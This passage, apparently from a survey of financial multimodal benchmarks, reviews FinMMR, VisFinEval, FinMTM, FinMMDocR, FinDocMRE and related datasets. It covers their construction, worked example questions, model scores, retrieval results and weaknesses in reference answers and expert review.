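Half of FinMMR's questions are in English, and Tang and colleagues converted them from existing benchmarks. The largest sources are CodeFinQA, with 795 questions, and DocMath-Eval, with 703. Only 77 come from FinanceMath. Another 287 come from MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro, so some of FinMMR is textbook material in a new format. The other half, 2,150 questions, is new and in Chinese. Tang and colleagues took images from 90 Chinese research reports, had the model Qwen-VL-Max draft multi-step questions, and checked the results. They also added 3,938 irrelevant images from the same reports,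 which a solver has to ignore.

Tang and colleagues give an example with a diagram of who owns whom among the Samsung companies. The question is by what percentage Samsung SDS's direct stake in a company called Multicampus exceeds the combined indirect stakes of Samsung SDI and Samsung Electronics. The solver needs four figures from the diagram:

- Samsung SDS owns 47.24% of Multicampus.
- Global Research owns 15.16% of Multicampus.
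- Samsung SDI owns 29.60% of Global Research.
- Samsung Electronics owns 29.80% of Global Research.

Samsung SDI and Samsung Electronics together own 29.60% + 29.80% = 59.40% of Global Research. Their indirect stake in Multicampus is that share of Global Research's own stake:

59.40% × 15.16% = 9.00504%

Subtracting this from the direct stake gives 47.24 − 9.00504 = 38.23496, or 38.23 after rounding, which is the reference answer.

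The arithmetic is simple, but a model can go wrong in several ways. If it skips the multiplication, it subtracts 59.40 from 47.24 and gets −12.16. If it counts only one of the two owners, it gets about 42.7. The solver also has to check for other routes through the diagram. If Samsung Electronics owned 20% of Samsung SDS, it would hold another 9.4% of Multicampus through that company, which the reference program would miss because it counts only the route through Global Research.

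The question's wording can also mislead. "The percentage by which" one stake exceeds another could literally mean the relative difference. The direct stake is 424.6% larger than the indirect one, but a model that gave that answer would get no credit. The expected answer is 38.23, which an analyst would call a difference in percentage points.

Tang and colleagues grade difficulty with a formula that counts parts of the reference program:

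difficulty = ln(operators) + ln(lines of code + pairs of brackets)

A question that needs one division in a four-line program gets a difficulty score of ln(1) + ln(4) = 1.39, below the average for the easy group, even if the idea behind it is obscure. Hard questions use 5.34 operators on average and easy ones 1.75. When models reasoned in words, their average accuracy fell from 73.33% on easy questions to 54.05% on medium and 38.14% on hard ones. The drop in accuracy reflects longer calculations more than deeper expertise.

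Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the hard questions, scoring 53.00% when it could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 48.40%. Across all the questions, Claude scored about 64%, barely ahead of the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick at 63.26%.

Having the models write a program for each question made little difference. On the hard questions, average accuracy rose from 36.20% to 37.64%, excluding one model that had largely lost the ability to write working code, and o1's score fell from 48.40% to 44.70%. By contrast, o1 made large gains on FAMMA's arithmetic questions. Tang and colleagues classified 32 of 100 sampled failures by Claude as numerical computation errors. Claude was writing programs in those runs, so a computer did the arithmetic, and most of these failures must have come from something else, such as units, rounding or the choice of steps.

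Tang and colleagues wrote a library of 3,133 financial functions, each with a description and code, and let models consult the most relevant ones. Four models gained between 2.76 and 4.31 points on 1,160 questions. In one case, a model had to work out how profit would change if a company switched to a different method of valuing its inventory. At first it added the whole difference between the two valuations, $82,000. After consulting the library, it correctly used only that year's change in the difference, $18,000. Textbook passages had barely helped models on FAMMA. Functions may have helped more because they contain the procedure itself, though the two experiments also used different models and questions.

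### Business tasks, dialogues and tools

Later benchmarks widened the range of tasks. *VisFinEval* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) grouped 15,848 Chinese questions by the parts of a financial firm. The front office handles customers and basic data, the middle office analyses investments, and the back office deals with risk and strategy. Qwen-VL-max had the best overall score, 76.3%. It scored 90.5% on candlestick charts but only 49.1% on questions about improving a financial strategy.

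Its 90.5% on VisFinEval's candlestick chart questions is weak evidence of a breakthrough, even though scores on MME-Finance are about 60%. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 81.1% on the same VisFinEval questions, so many of them must be quite easy, and most offer options or have short fixed answers. Knowing that a question uses a candlestick chart doesn't tell us much about how hard it is.

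VisFinEval also tests whether models can recognise the official seals stamped on Chinese documents. Step-1o-vision, a Chinese model, recognised 98.0% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute Claude's low score to its weak grasp of Chinese. Claude was well ahead on financial statistics, with 70.5% against 48.9%. An English-only benchmark would not have revealed Claude's weakness on seals, which could matter a great deal when checking Chinese contracts.

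CFBenchmark-MM is another Chinese benchmark from 2025, with about 9,000 questions by the count in *FinMTM*. As in most of the others, each question stands alone. FinMTM, from February 2026, adds conversations. Its 11,133 items consist of 6,169 dialogues averaging 4.25 turns, 3,964 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 agent tasks, in which a model has to call outside tools, such as a source of company data, to find the answer.

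Half of the multiple-choice questions have one right option. In the other half, the model has to pick out all the wrong options, and one mistaken choice means a score of zero. This takes firmer knowledge of the chart than recognising the right option. Each half has 1,982 questions, apparently built from the same originals. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 92.1% in the first half to 78.4% in the second, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 64.5% to 16.4%.

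Scores fall more steeply on the dialogues. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.5% on dialogues that test comprehension and 48.5% on those that test memory, where it has to connect information across pages and sources over a long conversation. No model scored higher on memory. A model grades the dialogues using a different checklist for each kind, so stricter grading of the memory dialogues may explain some of the 39-point gap.

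On *FinMTM*'s agent tasks, Gemini 3 Flash did best with 62.6%. On a harder version, in which the question doesn't directly name the company or other subject, it scored 53.6%. GPT-5's score fell further, from 49.7% to 35.9%, although its developers' usage rules limited it to part of the benchmark. Identifying the subject is a routine first step for an analyst, but most benchmark questions name it.

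A newer Chinese benchmark, CFMME, tests reading separately from answering. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes 6,052 items covering eight kinds of financial image. The best model answered 66.11% of the questions correctly and averaged 77.18 across detection, recognition and information extraction. The tasks use different measures, so the 11-point gap is only weak evidence that answering is harder than reading.

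### One model on five benchmarks

GPT-4o took part in five of these evaluations, which makes it possible to compare the benchmarks themselves. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Source | GPT-4o | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-Finance, English | Gan and colleagues | 63.18 | Qwen2-VL-72B, 65.69 |
| FinMME | *FinMME* | 46.56 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 52.54 |
| FinMMR | Tang and colleagues | 62.24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.02 |
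| VisFinEval | Liu and colleagues | 68.5 | Qwen-VL-max, 76.3 |
| FinMTM, one right option | *FinMTM* | 79.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 92.1 |
| FinMTM, memory dialogues | *FinMTM* | 38.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 48.5 |

GPT-4o's scores range from 39% to 79%, and both extremes come from the same benchmark. Question format and marking method account for much of that range. Saying that models score "about 50%" on financial charts therefore means little without the benchmark's name and the date. Most of the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025.

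The model that drafts the questions may also affect the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro wrote FinMTM's wrong answer options and dialogues, and it came first in five of the benchmark's eight categories. A Qwen model drafted VisFinEval's questions, and Qwen models took the first two places. But GPT-4o drafted MME-Finance's questions and came second, so drafting the questions doesn't guarantee a model first place.

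### What real images add and what short questions leave out

Testing models on real images reveals weaknesses that clean exam figures would not. GPT-4o scored about seven points lower on phone photographs than on computer screenshots, and FinMMR's irrelevant images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by roughly ten points. Seals, ownership diagrams and crowded trading charts rarely appear in textbooks.

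The questions are less realistic than the images. An analyst usually starts with a question and looks for a chart that helps answer it, but for much of this material a model started with a chart and wrote a question to fit it. One of FinMMR's showcase questions (Tang and colleagues) asks for the sum of a company's capital spending in the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, and then for the percentage decrease from the last quarter of 2021 alone to that total. The reference answer is −110.36, which means that spending more than doubled. The calculation takes skill, but an analyst would learn almost nothing about the company from the result, because two quarters of spending will nearly always exceed one.

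Short questions also leave out context that would settle what they mean. One FinMMR question is about the share of a company's receivables that it had earned but not yet billed. The share rose from 28.69% to 31.16%, and the reference answer is the difference, 2.47. Claude misread 5,658 as 5,058 and answered 21.5, which Tang and colleagues count as a perception error. But Claude had also calculated the increase relative to the earlier share, so its method gives 8.6 even with the correct figure, which is still wrong by the benchmark's standard.

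Another question is what a company's market capitalization was on a given day, to three decimal places. Claude gave the answer in billions, as most people in finance would, but the reference answer is 46184055450.078. Tang and colleagues list Claude's answer as a computation error, although the calculation was correct. The share price and the number of shares were in the accompanying text, so the question didn't require the image.

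The conventions of real tables can mislead the people writing the answers too. A table of a company's leased locations lists 9 for "Minnesota, New York" and 8 for "Illinois, Ohio, Maryland". The question is what percentage of all locations are in Texas, which has 19. Tang and colleagues say that Claude went wrong by counting each of these rows as one place, when each state should have its own 9 or 8. But their reference answer of 6.507% is 19 out of 292, a total that counts each row only once and includes 81 locations abroad. By their reading of the table, the total is 317 and the answer is 5.994%.

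The benchmarks also don't test whether models verify the data they are given. In interviews with finance professionals for *FinMME*, a hedge fund researcher described comparing several sources and verifying the data independently, and several experts said that the quality of research reports varies widely. A question about a single chart gives the model nothing to compare it with, and the reference answer assumes that the chart is right, so a model that trusts a wrong chart still gets full marks.

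## Questions that span text, tables and charts in long reports

Suppose Harrow's revenue chart is on page 12 of its annual report, the cost table on page 94 and the preferred dividends in a note on page 131. A model has to work out which figures it needs, find the pages they are on, and pick the right chart or table on each page. It can fail at this even if it reads charts perfectly, or it can find all three pages and then misread 600 as 580. Better search would fix the first failure, but the second requires more accurate reading.

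Researchers can separate errors in finding evidence from errors in interpreting it by asking the same questions twice, once with the whole document and once with only the pages that annotators marked as evidence. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) makes this comparison on general documents. *VELD-QA* (2026), another general benchmark, also marks the evidence within each page, because a model can find the right page but use the wrong table. In its tests of nine multimodal models, both locating and interpreting evidence were bottlenecks.

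### Three sources at once

*FCMR* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024), an early financial benchmark, gives models the sources they need and tests whether they can combine them. Each problem covers three companies and includes passages from their annual reports, a table of their accounts, a chart and three statements. Any number of the statements may be true, and the model has to pick out exactly the true ones, so a guess succeeds about one time in eight. Kim and colleagues drew each chart from some of the table's columns and then deleted those columns, so the figures appear only in the chart.

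Each statement in the 757 Easy problems depends on one source, each in the 728 Medium problems on two, and each in the 714 Hard problems on text, a table and a chart together. One Hard statement says that a company is due $43 million from subleases. It identifies the company as the one with the smallest current assets in the years when a certain cash-flow item at Abbott Laboratories was below 730.5. The solver gets the years from the table and the company from the chart, then checks the $43 million in the text.

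Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 75.4% of the Easy problems, 50.8% of the Medium ones and 30.4% of the Hard ones. OpenAI's o1 reached 43% on the Hard set. Both models date from 2024. The all-or-nothing marking makes the Hard scores look worse than they are. Claude judged 65.7% of the individual Hard statements correctly, and three independent judgements at that rate would all be right 28% of the time (0.657³), close to its score of 30.4%.

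Kim and colleagues also traced the models' reasoning on 40 problems. Claude and GPT-4o never looked in the wrong source, and the most common failure was not extracting the correct value from the right one. When software converted the charts to tables first, GPT-4o's Hard score rose from 24.4% to 32.9% and Claude's from 30.4% to 36.1%, so reading the charts was part of the difficulty. But the conversion also loses information, and Claude's Easy score fell by almost nine points.

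The problems are artificial. A script drew the charts, templates supplied much of the wording, and some column names are database codes. No analyst needs to know, for example, which company had the smallest current assets in the years when another company's cash-flow item was below 730.5. *UniFinEval* (2026) is closer to practice. Financial experts wrote its 3,767 questions by hand about text, images and video, for tasks such as auditing financial statements.

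### Calculations across fifty-page reports

FinMMDocR, published in December 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, has 1,200 problems based on 837 documents that average 50.8 pages. Half of the problems are in English and adapted from the text benchmark DocMath-Eval, whose documents the team turned back into page images. The other half are new questions about Chinese research reports. Each problem has a numerical answer, a Python program that produces it and a list of the pages with the evidence. On average, a solver has to extract 5.3 numbers and do 5.7 steps of calculation. In 65% of the problems, the evidence is on more than one page.

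One problem concerns a Chinese report on cuts to the American federal workforce. The question is how much the government would save in 2025, net of payments to people who leave voluntarily. The solver has to assume that the share of voluntary departures stays the same as in the first confirmed cuts. The evidence is on three pages:

- Markets expect 307,000 job cuts in 2025.
- Of the first 95,000 cuts, 75,000 were voluntary.
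- An employee costs $78,700 a year on average.
- People who leave voluntarily get eight months' pay, or $52,467.

The saving in pay is 307,000 × $78,700 = $24.16 billion. The number of voluntary departures is 307,000 × 75 ÷ 95 = 242,368, and paying them costs 242,368 × $52,467 = $12.72 billion. The difference, $11.44 billion, is the reference answer. An analyst might object that the calculation counts a full year's pay as saved for people who leave during the year.

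Two systems that searched for pages before answering found all three pages but still gave wrong answers, $236.78 billion and $232.05 billion. One read the figures as 30,700 job cuts at $7.87 million each, and the other as 307,000 at $787,000 each. Both mistakes make the saving in pay ten times too large. The correct figures are 30.7 and 7.87 in units of ten thousand, which Chinese reports usually use, so the systems probably found the right numbers and converted them wrongly.

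The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, scored 58.0% when it received the documents as page images, compared with 37.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models instead received text extracted from the pages by ordinary character-recognition software, Gemini rose to 53.8% and Claude to 48.6%, while o4-mini fell to 47.9%. *FinMMDocR* treats this as a sign that most models struggle with long visual input. The team also had to merge pages for most models and lower the resolution for some, including Claude, which may also have affected the image scores.

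The number of figures to extract affected scores much more than whether the evidence was spread over several pages. With page images, o4-mini scored 58.4% on problems with evidence on several pages and 57.3% on those with evidence on one. It scored 63.9% on problems with up to four extraction steps and 51.5% on those with five or more. GPT-4o scored 26.4% and 6.9% on the same two groups.

The benchmark contains very little evidence about charts on their own. The published percentages for problems that depend only on charts are all multiples of ten, which is consistent with there being about ten such problems. About 600 problems depend only on tables.

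The team classified 100 of o4-mini's failures, allowing more than one cause for each. The model failed to find or extract the right information in 78 cases, used wrong formulas or reasoning in 44, misunderstood the scenario in 33 and made arithmetic errors in five.

Some of these failures are at least partly due to the reference answers. In one example of an arithmetic error, the model was asked for the change in a company's cash conversion cycle, the number of days its money is tied up in stock and unpaid bills, and answered −1.63. The reference program calculates 1.63 but then replaces it with 7.42, with a note that this was done on instruction, so a model that got the sign right would still be marked wrong. In another problem, the exact difference between two averages is 2.585 − 2.00 = 0.585. A system that rounded this to 0.59 got no credit because the reference answer is 0.58 and the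 tolerance is only 0.2%.

### Charts inside whole reports

FinDocMRE, from May 2026, covers much of what FinMMDocR leaves out. It has 12,207 questions from 2,878 financial reports, and slightly more than half need more than one chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions from the images in each report, without the surrounding text, and financial researchers discarded any they found faulty. The models tested received the whole report as page images.

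The drafting instructions show how to make a question depend on several charts. The question may not name a chart, and it should identify a date through an event. One sample question is what share of total cost raw materials made up in the year sales peaked. The solver finds the peak in year 5 on the sales chart, then uses that year's figures from the cost table to calculate $3,400 million ÷ $8,000 million = 42.5%. Searching for "raw material cost" would find the table but not the year.

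The team kept only images that the report's text mentions, and that text often repeats the main numbers, so a model given the whole report could sometimes find an answer in the text without using the chart. This effect is probably small, since leading models did better when given only the relevant charts, cropped from the report.

Questions come in five formats. These are the scores in *FinDocMRE* of the best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and of Qwen3-Max, one of the weakest:

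| Format | Questions | Rule for credit | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right option | 3,439 | the right option | 79.12 | 49.96 |
| Several right options | 1,423 | exactly the right set | 58.05 | 27.69 |
| Exact number | 2,405 | the same number | 63.20 | 3.45 |
| Estimated number | 2,454 | within 5% | 37.82 | 11.86 |
| Free text | 2,486 | mark from 0 to 5, shown as a percentage | 82.4 | 70.2 |

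Gemini and the financial analysts who took the test both did worst on estimates, even though a 5% margin is much more generous than an exact match. Exact-number questions use figures printed on the chart or table, but for an estimate the solver has to judge the height of a bar or line against the axis, and small misreadings add up. Suppose a question asks for the product of 38 and 0.70, which is 26.6. A solver who reads the values as 39 and 0.72 is less than 3% off on each, but gets 28.08, which is 5.6% too high and counts as wrong. Subtraction magnifies misreadings further, as in the Harrow question.

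The reference answers to these questions are also estimates, which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted and the reviewers accepted. If a reference reading is 3% too high, a model that reads the chart 3% too low fails, even though both readings are equally far from the true value.

Free-text answers get high marks partly because they can earn partial credit. Three model judges compare each answer with the reference, and an essay about a company's prospects can get most of the credit even with one wrong number. Gemini averaged 4.12 out of 5 on free text. Qwen3-Max averaged 3.51 out of 5 but got 3.45% of the exact numbers right, so it is hard to treat the free-text mark as a measure of chart reading.

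*FinDocMRE* describes one failure in detail. The question requires the solver to multiply a capacity from one chart by a cost from another. The capacity chart has stacked bars, with one segment for plants in operation and another for plants under construction. The whole bar reaches about 95, but the operating segment is only about 38. On the cost chart, the top of the bar is at 0.8, and a diamond marks the base case at 0.7. The question specifies operating capacity and the base case, so the answer is:

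38 × 0.7 = 26.6

Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open-weight model, took the top of the bar in both charts:

95 × 0.8 = 76.0

Its answer is almost three times the correct value. Either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong, since 38 × 0.8 is 30.4 and 95 × 0.7 is 66.5. The model found both of the right charts and correctly read the most prominent marks, but it failed because it didn't use the legend to work out what each mark stood for. GPT-5 got the question right.

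Scores fell only slightly when questions used more charts. Excluding free text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.3% on questions with one chart and 57.2% on those with three or more. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as reports got longer. The team suggests that the charts for a question are often close together, so a model may not have to search further in a longer report.

### Finding the pages

Instead of giving a model a whole report, a retrieval system can rank the pages by how well they match the question and pass on only the best ones. *FinMMDocR* tests this with Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, a multimodal model from ByteDance. The model scored 29.25% with the whole document and 39.33% with pages chosen by ColQwen2.5, which compares the question with images of the pages. It scored 41.25% in an "Oracle" setting, where it presumably received the annotated evidence pages.

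Giving this model the right pages raises its score by about 12 points, but almost 59% of its answers are still wrong. Retrieval with ColQwen2.5 already achieves most of that gain. The model is limited mainly by how well it reads the pages and reasons about them, and o4-mini scored far higher without any retrieval.

Four more elaborate systems, which used several agents or rounds of search around the same model, did worse than ColQwen2.5 alone, scoring between 14.33% and 36.58%. Some missed pages because they looked for text and images that resembled the question. A question about operating cash flow, for example, may need the cost of goods sold and the stock levels, which it mentions only indirectly or not at all. Later steps also rarely checked the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake usually reached the answer.

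An analyst may also have to find the right document. *FinRAGBench-V* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,394 questions on a collection of about 112,000 page images from 2,209 financial documents. ColQwen2, which searches page images, had the right page among its top ten results for 90.1% of the Chinese questions and 85.9% of the English ones. The best system that searched extracted text did so for 42.7% and 36.4%. The gap may be smaller in other settings. Within single FinMMDocR documents, image search found 88.3% of the evidence in its top ten pages, and the same text-search system found 77.1%.

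*VL-DocIR* (2026), a general benchmark, counts a search as successful only if it returns every page needed to answer the question. The best system did this within ten results for 86.2% of the questions. Performance was worst when the evidence was in different documents, as it is when a question compares two companies' annual reports.

Zhao and colleagues gave multimodal models the ten pages that a search ranked highest for each question. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 58.1% of the Chinese questions and 69.2% of the English ones, while GPT-4o correctly answered 33.3% and 43.4%. The right page was nearly always among the ten, so most of the failures happened after the search.

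The best newer scores on this benchmark come from systems that let a model go back to the pages. In Liang, Lin and colleagues' *DocPilot* (2026), the model looks over small images of all the pages, opens some of them, zooms in on details, and writes code for calculations. It then checks its draft answer against the evidence and searches again if something is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.3% alone and 75.8% with DocPilot, and GPT-5.4 rose from 55.1% to 73.8%. GPT-5.4's gain came from tables (49.3% to 79.4%) and charts (60.0% to 78.7%), while its score on text hardly changed. DocPilot is given the documents, so these scores probably don't include a search through the whole collection, and they aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

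Earlier multi-step systems had lowered accuracy on FinMMDocR, and DocPilot's final check may explain part of the difference between its results and theirs. When Liang and colleagues removed the check in a test on general documents, DocPilot's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 64.9%, only 0.4 points above a system that simply chose pages and answered.

FinRAGBench-V also requires a model to cite the page its answer came from and draw a box around the relevant part. Zhao and colleagues used a model to judge whether the cited material covered the answer. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's cited pages covered its answer 92.2% of the time, but its boxes did so only 61.0% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 92.9% and 34.1%. An analyst following these citations would usually reach the right page but often have to search it for the evidence.

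These scores measure whether the cited pages support the model's answer, not whether the answer is correct. GPT-4o answered 33.3% of the Chinese questions correctly, and at least 58% of its answers were wrong but scored as fully supported by the pages it cited.

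## How experts write, check and explain the answers

A model gets credit for a correct answer only if the reference answer is also correct. Financial benchmarks differ widely in who writes the reference answers, who checks them, and what the checkers do when they find an error.

### From draft to reference answer

FinMR's questions came from exams and already had answers, so most of the work was cleaning and checking. According to *Understanding Financial Reasoning in AI*, software first extracted the text, formulas and images from the exams. GPT-4o then sorted the questions into mathematics and expertise and suggested a topic for each. Four annotators checked that every question matched its images, options, answer and explanation, corrected extraction errors, and removed explanations that were incomplete or not in English, which left 4,470 questions. Two PhD students then filled gaps in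 the explanations and rejected questions whose answers or explanations weren't good enough, which cut the set to 3,200.

Gan and colleagues built MME-Finance without examiners' answers. They wrote a few questions for each type of task, and GPT-4o used these as examples to draft questions about every image. People corrected the questions, GPT-4o drafted the answers, and people corrected those too. Three finance researchers had to agree on the answer to each complex subjective question. Financial experts then reviewed the answers again.

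To create CFMME's 790 questions about real financial images, the model Qwen3-VL-Plus first drafted ten questions per image. Experts chose among them and made some harder. A person and a model then answered each question separately. If the two answers agreed, one expert did a quick check. If they differed, three experts examined the question in depth and settled the answer.

*FinDocMRE* relied even more on its drafting model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote each question, any answer options, the answer, a list of the charts needed and a step-by-step derivation. The team withheld the text of the reports because it had distracted the model from the charts in early trials. They instructed the model to treat the charts as coming from a fictional source, to prefer "Year 1" to a real date, and to drop any question that a reader could answer by common sense without the chart. Three securities researchers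 then reviewed each draft. If any of them found a wrong figure, a vague phrase, an implausible option or a missing chart, the question was discarded without being corrected. About 55% passed, so the model must have drafted roughly 22,000 questions to produce the final 12,207.

*FinMMDocR*'s annotators repaired faulty questions where they could. For one half of the benchmark, they started with 759 candidates, discarded 159 that they couldn't fix, and revised 494 of the remaining 600. Most revisions corrected the record of which page or table a number came from, but 80 questions (13% of those kept) had faults in the solution program, such as a wrong formula or a misplaced variable. That share gives some idea of how many bad solutions would reach a benchmark without review.

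Discarding is simpler than repairing and keeps reviewers from introducing new mistakes, but it changes what the benchmark tests. FinDocMRE kept only questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered to the satisfaction of three experts, so a question was dropped if the model misread a crowded chart while drafting. Charts that the model couldn't read even in isolation are therefore likely to be scarce in the benchmark, although they would make some of the most useful questions, and repairing the answers would have kept them.

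### What "expert" means

The people described as experts range from students to researchers with ten years in the industry. *FIND* (Das, Vishal and colleagues, 2026) presents FinVQA, a benchmark of 3,150 English questions, 631 of them with images, and their translations into five Indian languages, for a total of 18,900. The questions come from Indian school textbooks and a professional programme for cost accountants. Four undergraduates annotated most of them, following 200 examples that two people with professional experience in finance had prepared.

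These are the most qualified reviewers for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Most qualified reviewers | What they reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| FinMR | Two finance PhD students who had passed the CFA and FRM examinations | The explanations |
| MME-Finance | Three finance researchers with at least ten years' experience | Complex subjective questions |
| CFMME, certificate examinations | Eight holders of several professional certificates | Examinations that they had passed, three reviewers to a question |
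| CFMME, real images | Three PhDs in economics or business and three analysts | All questions, with one or three reviewers to each |
| FinDocMRE | Three researchers with over three years at securities firms | All questions |
| FinVQA | Two people with professional experience in finance | The 200 examples and the final corrections |

CFMME's rule for examination questions matches reviewers to tasks most sensibly, since the best person to check an answer from a tax examination is someone who has passed it. FinMR's reviewers are well suited to their questions for the same reason. Holding the CFA charter requires several years of relevant work as well as passing the examinations, but a reviewer needs that experience only for questions such as those asking for investment advice, not for one about the Sharpe measure.

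Gan and colleagues say their annotators are experts with more than ten years in finance, but their description of the process attributes that experience only to the panel for complex subjective questions. Only 240 of the 1,171 English questions are in the category that requires financial knowledge or judgement, so the panel probably decided at most about a fifth of the answers. Many of the other questions ask for a number or label on the screen, which a careful person without a finance background could check.

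The time reviewers have matters as much as their qualifications. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME* reports that annotation and review took about 1,600 hours. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the 6,052 items, including those that needed three reviewers. FinDocMRE's reviewers had about 22,000 drafts to check. If the same three people each spent five minutes on every draft, each would have worked for about 1,850 hours, roughly a full-time year.

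Agreement between annotators is another sign of quality. Das and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 for FinVQA. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators would agree 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed about 83.5% of the time. They disagreed on about one comparison in six, and the two professionals had to catch the resulting errors in their final review.

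### When a tested model drafts the questions

In MME-Finance, GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, graded the models' responses, and was one of the models tested. It scored 2.5 points below Qwen2-VL-72B overall, so writing the test clearly didn't put it in first place. The results by task are more suspicious, because GPT-4o led on all four tasks that need financial knowledge or judgement, including by 6.4 points on risk warnings and 4.9 on investment advice. Qwen2-VL-72B led by 8.3 points on reading text and 11.9 on exact calculation.

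This pattern is expected if drafting the answers helps GPT-4o's score. A checker who finds a wrong number replaces it, but may fix only one sentence in a paragraph of advice, so that GPT-4o's choice of points becomes the standard. But Gan and colleagues attribute its lead to better language skills, which would produce the same pattern, and there are only 53 questions on investment advice. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rewrite those answers without GPT-4o and score the models again.

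CFMME allows a better test of whether drafting questions with a Qwen model favors Qwen models, because Qwen3-VL-Plus drafted only some of the benchmark's questions. The benchmark comes from a team at Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen models, and a Qwen3-VL model came first. On the questions about real images, which Qwen3-VL-Plus drafted, that model scored 54.94%, 3.6 points more than the best model from another company. On the textbook and examination questions, which no model drafted, it scored 77.27% and led by 7.1 points. If drafting had given Qwen models a large advantage, the lead should have been bigger on the questions about real images.

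In FinDocMRE, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished sixth of eleven models on questions it had drafted itself. It got only 36.22% of the exact-number questions right, although three experts had accepted all its reference answers. It was given the charts on their own when drafting and could write questions about whatever it could read, but in the test it had to find the same charts in a whole report. A drafting model therefore doesn't necessarily do well on its own questions, at least when the test conditions are harder than the drafting conditions. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first, but it is also a much stronger model.

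### When a person and a model agree

CFMME's review process focuses experts on the questions where a person and a model disagree, which seems the best use of their time. The process could miss errors when both are wrong in the same way.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, the person gets 90% right, the model gets 60% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 540 questions and both wrong on 40. If half of those 40 wrong pairs match, the quick check covers 560 agreed answers, of which 20 are wrong. But mistakes on charts are often related, because a legend with two similar colours or an axis that doesn't start at zero can mislead both the person and the model. If they make the same mistakes, up to 100 wrong answers could look confirmed, and an expert checking them quickly would have little reason to doubt them.

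These errors also affect the ranking, because a wrong reference answer that survives in this way is one that a model gave. Similar models are more likely to make the same mistake and get credit for it, while a better model that reads the chart correctly loses the point.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a benchmark of text questions on company reports. Before the main test, several models answered all the questions. People then reviewed every answer that the model judge had marked wrong, and they corrected the reference answer when it was at fault. This method takes little work, and it did find some mistakes. But nobody reviewed the answers that the judge had marked right, so any mistake shared by the model and the annotator remained. The corrections can also only raise the scores of the models that took part in the review.

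As a check that doesn't depend on a model, the team had two annotators independently answer 46 of the questions. It assumed that a person answers 82.8% of such questions correctly, a figure from earlier work. At that rate a single annotator gets about one answer in six wrong, so a second reader is well worth having. Some disagreements were over questions with no right answer. One question was about a company's "key financials", and there is no accepted definition of which figures are key.

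### Difficulty labels

According to the October 2025 paper on FinMR, GPT-4o also labelled each question's difficulty by the number of knowledge points it requires. This method is easy to apply to thousands of questions, but it doesn't measure how hard they are. The Harrow question about earnings per share needs at least three points (net income, preferred dividends and the average share count), all taught in introductory accounting courses. The spot-rate question that GPT-4o failed needs one, deriving spot rates from a bond that pays interest. By this count the Harrow question is harder, but most students would say the opposite. The count also depends on whether the labeller treats earnings per share as one point or three.

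GPT-4o's sorting of questions into mathematics and expertise has a similar weakness. The checks listed for that stage compare questions with their images, options, answers and explanations, but no check is listed for whether GPT-4o sorted them correctly. Some questions could reasonably go in either group, such as one about market risk that needs a single multiplication. The finding that models do about ten points worse on mathematics depends on this sorting.

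Benchmarks can also use model behaviour to identify difficult items. CFMME used two models to transcribe each image of a seal, table or formula, and favoured images on which the models disagreed. This method finds hard images, but also smudged ones that nobody can read with certainty. FinVQA has 6,282 easy, 6,384 moderate and 6,234 hard questions because Das and colleagues balanced the three levels. Its hard questions are the hardest third of a collection that includes school textbooks, so they aren't comparable with the hard questions in FinMMR.

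Models did much worse on the questions that FinMMR's formula rated hard, which makes its difficulty labels more convincing, at least as a guide to which questions models will get wrong.

### What explanations are for

Interest cover measures how easily a company can pay the interest on its debts. It is operating profit divided by interest. In 2025, Harrow had revenue of $600 million, cost of sales of $360 million and operating expenses of $120 million, so its operating profit was $120 million. Interest was $20 million, so the reference answer is 120 ÷ 20 = 6.0.

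Suppose a model calculates interest cover by dividing operating expenses, instead of operating profit, by interest. Operating expenses and operating profit were both $120 million in 2025, so the model answers 6.0 and gets full marks. The mistake would show up for 2024, when operating profit was $104 million and operating expenses were $116 million, because the model would answer 5.8 instead of 5.2. A benchmark that has only the 2025 question and checks only the final answer can't distinguish this model from one that calculates interest cover correctly.

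An explanation lets a grader compare the model's steps with a correct set. The grader needs judgement, because there is usually more than one valid method. For example, a model could add tax of $25 million and interest of $20 million back to Harrow's net income of $75 million, and reach the same operating profit of $120 million without mentioning revenue. A grader who accepted only the explanation's steps would wrongly fail this answer.

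Explanations help reviewers catch errors before any model takes the test. A reviewer who sees only 1.25 for Harrow's earnings per share has to solve the whole problem to find out what is wrong with it. If the derivation shows "70 ÷ 56", the reviewer can see that someone used the year-end share count. FinDocMRE's guidelines require reviewers to reject any question whose derivation skips a step or cites a value that isn't in the chart. However, a fluent derivation can persuade reviewers of a wrong answer, especially when the same model wrote both. Reviewers would be safer solving the question before reading the derivation.

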